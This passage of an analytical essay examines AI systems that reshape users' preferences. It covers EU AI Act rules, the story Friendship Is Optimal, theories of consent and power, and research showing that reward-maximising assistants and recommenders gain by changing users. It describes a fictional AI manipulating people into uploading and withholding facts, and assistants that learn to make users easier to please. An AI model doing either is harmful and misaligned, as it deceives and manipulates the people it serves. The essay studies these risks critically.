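3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

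All four conditions must hold. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

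The Commission takes a view on several of the philosophical disputes. It says the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings. But incidental manipulation does not count if the company took reasonable precautions. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so the Commission agrees with Benn and Lazar that manipulation need not be hidden. The Commission does not consider a program that openly offers to teach a language by subliminal methods manipulative if users freely choose it.

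The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Psychological harm may build up slowly. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour, with a risk of suicide.

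Other systems fall outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely, such as a companion designed to be more engaging without creating unhealthy dependence, or a music service that infers users' moods and picks suitable songs. The most surprising example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission reasons that the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. So Article 5 allows a machine to change someone's desires by methods they can't perceive, as long as the change is good for them. Other laws may still apply. But a government that used a similar chatbot to stop people wanting jobs could argue that they were better off too. To decide whether anyone had been harmed, a court would first have to decide what is good for a person.

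Greta would probably lose her case. Her assistant did not deceive her, it is debatable whether it used a manipulative technique, and she is calm, healthy and employed.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes extending the ban to systems that purposefully distort people's preferences, not only their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues were commenting on an earlier version, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. They argue that a system could distort people's preferences now and harm them only much later, when they act on those preferences, and that the law might miss the connection. The Commission has since narrowed this gap. Under its guidelines, the timing of the harm does not matter if the harm is reasonably likely, and impairing someone's decisions can include distorting how they form opinions and beliefs.

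The proposal would make it easier to bring a case about a slow change like Greta's. But someone would have to show that her preferences were distorted and had not just changed, which again requires a comparison with what she would have wanted otherwise. The proposal would also keep the harm requirement, which is the bigger obstacle in Greta's case because the system changed both her preferences and her behaviour, and she doesn't mind. An earlier paper, *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), considers a wider definition of harm, which would include harm to people's time and to their right to an opinion that nobody has manipulated. Greta could then complain about the eighteen months even if she was happy throughout. Without some limit, though, this wider definition might also cover much of the advertising industry.

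Article 5 separately prohibits AI systems that harm people by exploiting their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says that temporary unemployment may be such a situation, but loneliness is not. The carpenter might therefore be protected from a system that exploited his unemployment. He would still have to show that the system had done him significant harm, and the company's lawyers could cite his contentment as evidence that it had not.

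## A fictional AI that must obtain consent, and whether that consent counts

The carpenter would have a stronger case if the law barred anyone from changing what he wants without his prior consent. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about a very powerful AI that must follow such a rule. The AI obeys it, and nearly everyone on Earth consents.

### Values, friendship and ponies

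In the story, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony* and hires a studio run by Hanna, an expert in AI. She builds an AI that runs the game in the character of Princess Celestia, a ruler in the cartoon. The AI's only aim is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. Hanna hurries because she fears somebody else will build a worse AI first. One of her earlier systems, made for a game about Norse gods, showed signs that it would try to take over the world before her studio shut it down.

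Celestia then invents a way to copy a human mind into the game. The process destroys the person's body, and the person then lives as a pony in a world called Equestria. Celestia is not allowed to coerce anyone into this, and is not allowed to alter anyone's mind without verbal or written consent. But according to *Friendship is Optimal*, an entry in TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling, the consent need not be informed, and saying the right words is enough.

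Everyone in Equestria is healthy and nobody ages. Celestia designs a separate part of the world, called a shard, around each person's tastes and fills it with suitable friends. Hardly anyone gets bored, even after millions of years, and those who do can ask her to remove the boredom. Meanwhile, she takes apart the Earth and then other star systems to build more computers, and destroys any intelligent species that does not fit her definition of "human". TV Tropes says that readers sometimes miss the story's warning because Equestria looks so attractive.

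*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the website that hosts the story, argues that no AI at the time resembled Celestia, because none pursued a single formal goal as she does. AI systems have since become much better at acting on their own. But the story's question about consent does not depend on how the AI works, because a health ministry could follow Hanna's rule just as faithfully, with similar results.

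### How Celestia gets a yes

Celestia makes each person a different offer. David is a lonely student who has had no luck with girlfriends, so she gives him a bleak theory of what women want and invites him to a world where things are different. Readers never learn whether the theory is true, but it persuades him. Many of the first people to upload are dying and need little persuasion. A girl called Rachel, whose mother abuses her, runs away to one of the upload centres.

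Lars, who has made a lot of money from the game, thinks ponies are for girls. Celestia is not allowed to force him, but she can arrange events around him. As more people leave for Equestria, there is less for him to buy. He complains that arranging events like this is coercion, and she answers that it is not under the definition her makers gave her. At an upload centre he gets drunk on one virtual beer, which suggests she has put alcohol into his blood, and he agrees to go.

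His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that Celestia could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused this if she had offered it at the start. He asks why she did not arrange for him to come to want the change. She stares at him, and he realises that she has done that. He asks for the change, and afterwards he is happy.

She also never stops asking for consent. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' second thoughts, notes that she counts even a yes said in anger, and that she lets one man die when she could have given him medical help. The last man on Earth dies without agreeing, and she then dismantles the planet.

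### Did they really agree?

Lars was drunk when he agreed, so no hospital would accept his consent. The other cases are harder. Celestia rarely lies, because people would stop trusting her if they caught her, but she leaves out important facts, such as that she adjusts every mind during the upload so that the new pony can walk on four legs and finds other ponies attractive. A patient who agrees to have his appendix removed has not agreed to let the surgeon change whom he finds attractive. Nobody can tell David whether he will wake up as a pony or die and leave a copy behind, but he could still give informed consent if Celestia told him that nobody knows.

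Suppose Celestia tells David all this and he is sober. Nobody threatens him, but she chooses her arguments because they will work on him, which on some accounts is already manipulation. An estate agent also chooses arguments that will work, but his customers often walk away, so a sale is some evidence that the house suited the buyer. Celestia could have persuaded almost anybody, so David's consent is very little evidence that Equestria suits him.

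Her persistence would be a problem even if she were not skilled at persuasion. Suppose a man is firmly against uploading, but on any given day there is a one in 200 chance that grief or exhaustion will make him say yes. If she asks him daily, the chance that he is still refusing after a year is about 16 per cent (0.995^365), and after two years it is under 3 per cent. Because she can ask again after every refusal but he can never take back an agreement, the consent rule favours Celestia even if she never misleads him.

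The dying patients have no acceptable alternative, but they can probably still consent if they know what they are agreeing to, just as a sick woman with only one cure can. Rachel needed a safe home, and a decent society would have found her one on Earth. The people who hold out longest lose their alternatives because everybody else has left. Each neighbour was entitled to leave, and nobody meant to close the shops and hospitals, but those who remain must choose between Equestria and ruins. Celestia could easily have kept a hospital open. She is therefore partly responsible for how bad the alternative is, and can't treat their agreement as a free choice.

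### One small yes after another

Lars would have refused if he had been asked at the start to become a pony altered to enjoy being one. He got there in two steps, and the first made him want the second. His consent was invalid anyway because he had been drinking, but a series of valid consents can also lead someone to an outcome they would have refused at the start.

Suppose the carpenter decides twelve matters for himself, including his bills, his meals and how he spends his afternoons. He is willing to hand over one to an assistant, but would refuse to hand over more than three at once. Every January the assistant offers to take over one more. It describes the offer truthfully, he can refuse without losing anything, and he can take the matter back whenever he likes. Each handover seems a small change from what he is used to, so he accepts. After twelve years he leads a wholly passive life,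 which he would have refused at the beginning. He agreed to each handover, but he never agreed to give up all twelve matters.

His standards may have shifted along the way, but they need not have. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero, and he cannot feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking. If he takes them all, he ends up with $10 million and in such pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to where he started.

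But most lives are full of steps like these. A student who despises landlords inherits a flat, lets it to a friend, then buys another, and by fifty owns a street of flats. At twenty he would have been horrified, yet nobody has wronged him. His choices aren't invalid just because they led to a life he would once have refused.

It matters more whether somebody else knew where the steps were leading. If the assistant's makers have watched a million customers start by handing over their bills and end up deciding nothing, they need to tell the carpenter before he first agrees, or his consent is not informed. If they honestly don't know, each of his consents is valid, and the outcome may be regrettable but nobody has wronged him. Once their records show the pattern, they can no longer claim not to know.

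Quinn advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and keeping to it. The carpenter could tell the assistant at the start never to take over more than four matters. The assistant could also remind him every year how much has changed since the beginning, though, as with Greta, this would help mostly in the early years.

### Power over people with no complaints

By the end of the story, Celestia decides where everyone lives and what happens around them. This makes her a ruler as well as a provider of treatment, so it makes sense to ask whether people's agreement gives her the right to rule.

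In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued against colleagues who studied power by watching open disputes and noting who won. Others had already replied that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up at all. Lukes added that the powerful can also shape what others want, so that people accept their place and have no complaint. He thought this might be the most effective kind of power because it leaves no visible conflict.

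He relied partly on Matthew Crenson's study of two steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed rules against air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to say anything. The study is good evidence that a powerful firm can keep a subject off the agenda, but weaker evidence that the firm changed what people wanted, since they may have hated the smoke but worried about their jobs.

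Anyone making such a claim has to tell shaped acceptance from ordinary agreement, which is difficult. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when a power over them weakens. Some low-caste Hindus converted to other religions when they had the chance, so they had evidently not accepted their low position as fully as their superiors supposed. The political scientist James Scott later argued that oppressed people usually pretend to accept their position, but complain freely among themselves. In both cases, there is evidence because the shaping was incomplete. If it had worked perfectly, nobody would have converted, and an observer might have concluded that everyone was satisfied.

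Lukes originally defined power as affecting people against their interests. On that definition, Celestia has no power over anyone for whom Equestria is good, although she could delete them all tomorrow. In the second edition of his book (2005), he accepted that power is a capacity, which its holder may use kindly or not use at all. The later definition is clearly better, and it means that the ponies' happiness does not settle who should be in charge of them.

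### When acceptance counts

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a rule for deciding when people's acceptance of their ruler supports his claim to authority. In an essay published after his death, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argues that a state must be able to offer a justification to everyone it claims authority over. Otherwise it is simply one group of people terrorising another. But people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the power that needs justifying produced that acceptance. A ruler who can produce acceptance will have it whether his claim is good or bad, so it does not support his claim, for the same reason that grateful patients were poor evidence for a clinic.

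The ruler may still govern well. Mustapha Mond may be right that the World State is the best way to keep two billion people alive, but he can't use the Epsilons' contentment to prove it.

Williams was writing about coercive power, but his reasoning applies to anyone who can bring about acceptance at will. It therefore applies to Celestia even if, as her defenders could say, she coerces nobody.

But every society shapes its members' acceptance of it. Democracies teach children that democracy is good long before the children can assess the arguments, and most adults in a democracy accept it at least partly because they were taught to as children. If Williams's rule excludes all acceptance of this kind, then no government has ever been legitimate, and Celestia's is no less legitimate than a democratic one.

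Williams's reply, developed in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), is that we should ask whether people would still accept the arrangement if they properly understood how they came to accept it. A peasant who obeys the king because he believes that the royal family descends from the sun may well stop believing it if he learns that the king's grandfather paid a poet to invent the story. A woman whose school taught her to value elections can learn that the ministry hoped mainly for quiet voters and still value elections, because she has seen governments lose and leave office, a reason that does not depend on her school.

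This seems the right way to distinguish the two, but Lars passes the test. Before Celestia altered his brain, he found out how she had brought him to want the change, and he still wanted it. Finding out corrected a false belief about his decision, but it couldn't remove the real misery she had arranged. The test is worthless unless it also requires that people can act on what they learn. If Lars had been able to go home and had chosen to stay, his acceptance would mean much more.

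A thorough treatment could also leave people unmoved by the truth about it, like the man on the strong pill. But in a large population, unlike with a single patient, we can compare people who have had the treatment with people who haven't. Suppose, for example, that 95 per cent of people who have lived with a soothing AI system for ten years approve of it. If 90 per cent of people who have never used it also approve once they know all about it, the system probably didn't produce much of the approval. If only 30 per cent do, the system may have produced most of it. The gap doesn't show which group is right, because the people who have never used the system are also shaped by their upbringing, which may have given them an exaggerated respect for work. The comparison also becomes impossible once everyone uses the system.

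### The case against one good life for everyone

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger raise an objection that applies even if people's acceptance is genuine. They worry about phones, homes and workplaces that steer people towards easy satisfaction. They think it would be wrong to build one conception of the good life into everyone's surroundings, because people would lose the freedom to work out and live by another. They want people to keep the "freedom to be off", meaning some room to live away from systems that shape them.

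In one example, a school programme gave Frischmann's young son a watch to record how active he was. The boy was delighted, but his father worried that the watch might teach children that it is normal for somebody to monitor their bodies, which concerned him more than the data did. A single watch does no harm, but a child who has worn one since he was six may never think to object to the next device.

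John Stuart Mill had already made the practical side of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). People disagree about how to live, and some of them must be wrong, so it helps to have different ways of life to compare. If a designer makes people content with idleness and has overlooked something important, those who live differently may notice, but if nobody does, the mistake may last as long as the design.

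There are billions of ways to live in Equestria, but all of them depend on one designer's idea of what satisfying a person means. Celestia chooses each person's neighbours to please him, so he rarely meets anyone who thinks he is living badly. He also cannot have a life without ponies. Celestia could reply that Equestria is still the most varied society in history, since everyone has a shard designed for him. She even makes plants that taste of meat for ponies who miss it.

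A better reply is that surroundings are never neutral. A town built for cars favours people who like driving, and a country where shops close on Sundays favours churchgoers. Even a society that values choice above all else makes life harder for those who want to follow a strict tradition. Frischmann and Selinger's argument therefore cannot require neutrality, but it can require that no single designer controls everyone's surroundings and that people who dislike one design can move to another, as the Amish can live without cars in a country built for driving.

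### People made to be content

Butterscotch, David's girlfriend in the game, is a pony whom Celestia at first controls directly. When David uploads, Celestia gives Butterscotch a mind of her own, with most of her old history but without her memories of being bullied. She loves David and is happy. Nobody could have asked for her consent, because Celestia settled what she would want before she existed as a person.

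Some philosophers think nobody has wronged a being like Butterscotch. If Celestia had not designed her to be content with David, she would not have existed, and there would have been a different pony or none. Her life is worth living, so it is hard to say that Celestia's design made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Steve Petersen has argued similarly that it could be permissible to create an artificial person who truly wants to do our laundry. She would enjoy her work more than many people enjoy theirs.

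Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that anyone who creates an AI with the moral standing of a person should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. One of their examples is a conscious space probe whose designers made it glad to fly into the sun. The probe doesn't object, but that may be because its makers designed it never to think its own life worth keeping. In a more disturbing case, from *Friendship Is Optimal*, Celestia can satisfy even a murderer's values by designing ponies to be his victims, some of whom enjoy it. If contentment were all that mattered, we would have to approve of this arrangement.

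Petersen's side is right that these beings are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, but someone can wrong a person without making her worse off, for example by reading her diary and telling nobody. The more convincing complaint on Butterscotch's behalf is that Celestia chose her desires for someone else's benefit and made it unlikely that she would ever want anything else. We do not think parents wrong a second child by having her to keep the first one company, as long as she can grow up to want other things.

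The non-identity problem does not excuse Mond. The technicians stunted an embryo that could have grown into a cleverer person, so an Epsilon can be worse off than he would have been. It also does not excuse a government that raises children to be content with idle lives, since the same children could have been raised differently. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Every upbringing closes off some choices, and a child of concert pianists probably loses the chance to be a gymnast. But teaching a child never to want any demanding activity closes off many choices at once.

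These children might grow up happy, and it would be arrogant to assume they were badly off because their grandparents would have hated such a life. But they could still fairly ask why somebody had decided for them.

### What a legitimate programme would need

A government might still want to offer people without work a treatment that made them content. It would have to limit the offer to adults and tell them more than a doctor usually tells a patient. The carpenter would need to know what the treatment does, who gains if he accepts, and where people who took the first step had ended up five years later. He should hear this from someone who has refused the treatment as well as from someone who likes it.

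He must also be able to refuse without penalty. His income could not depend on his answer, and officials could not keep asking him. A fixed rule, such as one offer every five years, would prevent them from waiting to ask him on a bad day. The government would also have to protect him from being harmed indirectly when other people accept. If most of his neighbours accept and the evening classes close for lack of students, he loses the classes even though nobody has punished him for refusing. Keeping them open would be expensive but fair, because the government's offer would have changed the town he lives in.

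Reversal is more difficult, because a contented man will not ask for it. The treatment would therefore have to stop on a date he chose beforehand, perhaps after six months, for long enough that he could judge it free of its effects. It would resume only if he consented again. If a treatment cannot wear off, no government should offer it to healthy people, since the only evidence of their approval would come after the treatment had made them unable to object.

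Independent reviewers would have to check all this, with access to the programme's records and the power to stop it. They could not have taken the treatment themselves, and the ministry that saved money by it should not appoint them. They also should not rely on advice from the AI system that recommends the treatment. They would need untreated people to compare with the treated ones. Treating the whole population would leave no one for comparison or to serve as a reviewer, so even a popular programme would have to stop well short of that.

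## An assistant trained to please and its reason to change the user

Rules like these apply to a government that has decided to make people content. But a company that trains an assistant to satisfy its users might unintentionally produce one that makes them easier to satisfy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

If a social media company scores its recommender system on clicks, the system can raise its score by learning what a user likes or by changing what he likes. Ashton and Franklin restate Russell's point that a recommender predicts its users better if it makes them more predictable. Suppose a man with broad tastes clicks on 3 of every 10 videos because the system often guesses wrong. If months of angry political videos led him to click on 6 of every 10, as long as they were angry, the score would double.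 This could happen without anyone at the company wanting him angry, and without the system having a concept of anger, because training keeps whatever behavior raises the score.

A system can also gain by making people want things that are easy to supply. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post on AI safety, argues that we should expect this from any AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences and is able to change them. It might create fanatics, who want one thing that the AI can easily provide, or yes-men, who agree to whatever it suggests. The post proposes testing for such tampering by adjusting the AI's scoring slightly and checking whether it would then steer people towards different values. This would catch an AI that makes fanatics, because the easiest goal to satisfy depends on the scoring. It would miss one that makes yes-men, who are convenient under almost any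 scoring and are also the people most likely to lead passive lives.

### Russell's remedy

Russell wants machines to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Quanta Magazine describes a game in which a robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room's value to her is between −40 and +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Harriet will refuse whenever the value is negative, which leaves a 60% chance of a booking worth 30 on average.

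This works because Harriet's answer reveals a preference that Robbie cannot change. If a week of brochures could make Harriet love the room she had hated, Robbie could show her the brochures, then ask and get a yes. As with Celestia, requiring a system to ask people does not protect them if it can influence their answer.

Russell recognises that changing preferences are a major difficulty for his approach, and suggests that machines could learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a new reader's summary of the book, reports two further replies. The first is that a machine should optimise people's actual preferences rather than a stand-in for them. That would help where machines optimise for clicks, which people often regret, but a preference that a machine has changed is still an actual preference. The second is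 to consider preferences about whole lives, as if a person could watch films of her possible futures and pick one, though she might pick a different film after the machine had changed her.

### A model in which the person can change

Russell is also one of the researchers who turned this problem into mathematics. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts step by step. It has four parts:

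- *S*, the states the world can be in
- *A*, the actions the machine can take
- *T*, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- *R*, the reward function, which scores each step

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout, which assumes that the person whose wishes it represents will always want the same things.

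The researchers add a set Θ of cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ covers everything in a person's head that affects how she scores events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function *R*_θ. The full model is ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩, and its transition function is *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ). This means that what the machine does today affects both the world and the person tomorrow.

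"Optimal" then becomes ambiguous, because a whole policy can be scored by the preferences the person has in any one cognitive state, including for the days when the person is in a different state. If one policy scores best by all these sets of preferences, the machine should follow it. If no policy does, the researchers call the situation normatively ambiguous. Somebody then has to choose a rule *U*(ξ) for scoring a whole history ξ, and that choice determines which changes in the person the machine will treat as improvements.

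Two of the paper's examples show why the numbers alone cannot determine whether an AI should influence someone. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender shows them to him, he will come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her off the sofa, but once she has exercised, she will be glad of the nudges. Most people would probably leave Bob alone, and many would nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way because their models are numerically identical. One could reply that the models leave out the relevant difference, which is that Bob comes to believe things that are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice.

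### Ana's furniture

Ana is a fictional amateur carpenter. Each day, her AI assistant can either help her build furniture, play her soothing entertainment, or do nothing. One day of the entertainment permanently changes what she wants.

| Action | Original Ana's daily score | Changed Ana's daily score |
|---|---|---|
| Help with furniture | 4 | 1 in one version, −1 in another |
| Soothing entertainment | −10 | 6 |
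| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company adds up the scores Ana gives each day at the time. Over *H* days, helping scores 4*H*. Soothing scores −10 on the first day and 6 on each later day, for a total of −10 + 6(*H* − 1), or 6*H* − 16. The totals are equal when 4*H* = 6*H* − 16, which gives *H* = 8.

| Days | Helping | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −10 |
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 36 | 38 |
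| 30 | 120 | 164 |
| 365 | 1,460 | 2,174 |

An assistant that plans nine or more days ahead scores highest by soothing Ana at once, because helping her first only delays the higher scores. With a month to plan for, it would make her stop wanting to build her furniture, although it would help her build it if it looked only a week ahead.

If final Ana scores everything, soothing wins 6 to 4 even over a single day, because one day is enough to change her and she then approves of what happened. Soothing never wins if original Ana does all the scoring, since she gives it −10 every day however much her later self enjoys it. In a similar case from the paper, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. Easing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so the assistant does that, and she ends up eating badly and sincerely content.

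One could object that if Ana dreaded losing her interest in furniture, she would give the first day a score far below −10, to cover all the days she would lose. The paper considers a similar objection about Bob. But if his original self may lower a score to block the change, his changed self may also raise one to secure it, and neither has any reason to stop.

Adding up daily scores can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0. The intervention turns them into someone who scores inaction at 25 and the intervention at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but repeating the intervention scores 20 a day after the first day, while leaving the person alone scores only 5. Adding up scores would also favour a drug that made someone rate everything more highly, even if they would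 rather not be on it.

### When changing the person pays

Carroll and colleagues prove that Ana's case is one of a broad class. Their theorem covers situations with two possible selves and no randomness, in which a particular action turns the first self into the second for good. Let θ₀ be the original self and θ₁ the changed one. Let *s*₀ be the state at the start and *s*′ the state just after the change, and write r̄ for the average score per step in the very long run, as the person gives it at each moment. The theorem applies if some policy π satisfies

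r̄(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that never changes the person. If this holds, then for any long enough horizon every optimal policy will change her.

If a changed person can give higher scores in the long run than the original person ever would, a system that adds up scores over a long enough time does best by changing her. The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the change and then follows π. Whatever the policy loses on the way is a fixed amount, while its advantage afterwards grows with the number of steps and eventually outweighs that loss.

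For Ana the long-run averages are 6 and 4. Over *H* days, soothing leads by 2*H* − 16 points, or 2 − 16/*H* a day, which is negative at first but approaches 2. A stronger objection from Ana would only delay soothing's lead. If she scored the first day at −1,000, the totals would be equal after 503 days and soothing would lead from day 504.

The theorem is about the best policy, which a real system may never find. Real tastes also fade, and Ana might get bored with the entertainment. A longer horizon can also help in some cases. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it and one that plans further may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also give the system time to make people addicted.

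### Eight ways to choose whose score counts

The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might give an assistant. The table applies them to Ana and covers only three fixed plans (always helping, always soothing and always doing nothing). It assumes that she would stay as she is if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | Whose score counts | Best plan for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is each day | Help for up to 7 days, a tie at 8, soothe from 9 |
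| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | Soothe |
| Initial reward | Ana as she was at the start | Help |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become without the assistant | Help |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana each day, but the plan must leave her development as it would have been | Help |
| Myopic reward | Ana today, ignoring later days | Help |
| Privileged reward | One version of Ana, chosen by somebody | Help or soothe, depending on the choice |
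| ParetoUD | Every possible Ana, compared with doing nothing | Help if changed Ana scores it at 1, nothing if at −1 |

Carroll and colleagues think several existing training methods resemble objectives near the top of the table. Recommenders that plan ahead add up clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward, since an answer can influence the person before she judges it. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, because most of the methods don't account for changing preferences.

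Initial reward gives a good answer for Ana, but that depends on when the designers measure her preferences. If they do so after a year of soothing, the assistant will go on soothing her, and if she regains her interest in furniture, the assistant will try to remove that interest again. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Retraining the assistant later may not help, because Ana may ask to stay in the state it has kept her in. A therapy chatbot with this objective could encourage the unhealthy ways of thinking that its user approved of when he signed up, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

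Following someone's original wishes can also change them in ways that make them miserable. The paper adapts Parfit's example of a would-be poet into Derek, who wants to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now scores each step at −10.

Natural shifts reward takes into account the changes that would have happened anyway, so it avoids some lock-in, but it can still lead an assistant to push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward prevents this, but it would also stop an assistant from teaching Ana to love a kind of joinery she would never have discovered. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only inaction.

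Short-sighted systems have less opportunity to change people, but it is hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system plans only one recommendation at a time. But the paper shows that if the company keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans far ahead.

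ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every possible self scores the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π according to self θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that cannot be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career was better, but every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

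For Ana, soothing always fails, because her original self gives it −10. If changed Ana scores help with furniture at 1, helping passes, since both selves prefer it to nothing. If she scores it at −1, helping fails too, and only inaction passes. This seems much too cautious, because changed Ana, who will exist only if the assistant creates her, can stop it from helping Ana as she is now.

The rule can also be too permissive if the assistant is allowed to mix its actions. Suppose it helps for three days and soothes on the fourth, and changed Ana scores help at −1. Original Ana's total is 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, and changed Ana's is 3 × (−1) + 6 = 3. Both totals are above zero, so the rule allows the plan even though it permanently changes what Ana wants. The model includes a score for the entertainment but no separate score for Ana's objection to being changed by it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge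 this limitation and suggest letting people score the transition from one self to another. The assistant would then also need to know which transitions are legitimate, which is the question Ammann's jazz examples raised.

All eight objectives assume that the designers know every possible Ana and how she would score each event. Real designers would have to estimate this from her behaviour. But more information would not remove the disagreement between her selves, and the researchers conclude that there may be no single correct objective. They remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory, people manage to help friends and children whose wishes change.

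### Have recommender systems changed people this way?

Russell wrote that recommender algorithms were already changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A sceptic can accept that the incentive exists and still doubt that it has had this effect. Changing someone's tastes takes a long time and the gain in predictability is uncertain, whereas showing him something he already wants to click on produces clicks immediately. If extreme videos attract clicks today, training will favour them even if they change nobody's tastes.

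Even if a platform shows people extreme videos and its users become more extreme, we would still need to know that the change made them easier to please and that the system's training favoured it for that reason. Ashton and Franklin explain that this is hard to establish because, when a recommender's results improve, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the system may have changed them.

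Simulations show that the mechanism can work. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems which plan far ahead have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a model on past user behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change its users, so that designers could penalise unwanted changes before releasing it. The method worked on simulated users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis, also demonstrates manipulation in a simulation, but states that this does not prove that such manipulation is happening now.

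*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to play 50 film fans and recommended only action and horror to them. The simulated fans rated those genres more highly as they saw more recommendations, especially after 20 pages. This may show only that language models imitate a known human tendency to like what is familiar.

Audits of real platforms have produced conflicting results. Researchers usually run them with automated accounts that pose as viewers and record what the platform offers. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) found that YouTube's recommendations matched an account's politics and grew steadily more extreme. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared accounts that copied real people's viewing with accounts that switched to following the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan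 viewing, especially for the heaviest partisan viewers. The researchers concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) lists further audits on each side. In one German study, chains of recommendations gradually replaced sad videos with happier ones. This audit comes closest to Ana's soothing entertainment, but like the others it measured the videos and not the viewers. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of this literature, finds more evidence that recommenders narrow what people see than that they shut people off from everything else.

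Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people chose what to watch from four suggestions at a time. Some people saw three suggestions that took the same side as the last video and one that took the other, while others saw an even split. The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

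This is good evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalises most people. But the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, vulnerable group. In Ana's case, an experiment that stopped before the ninth day would show no reason to soothe her.

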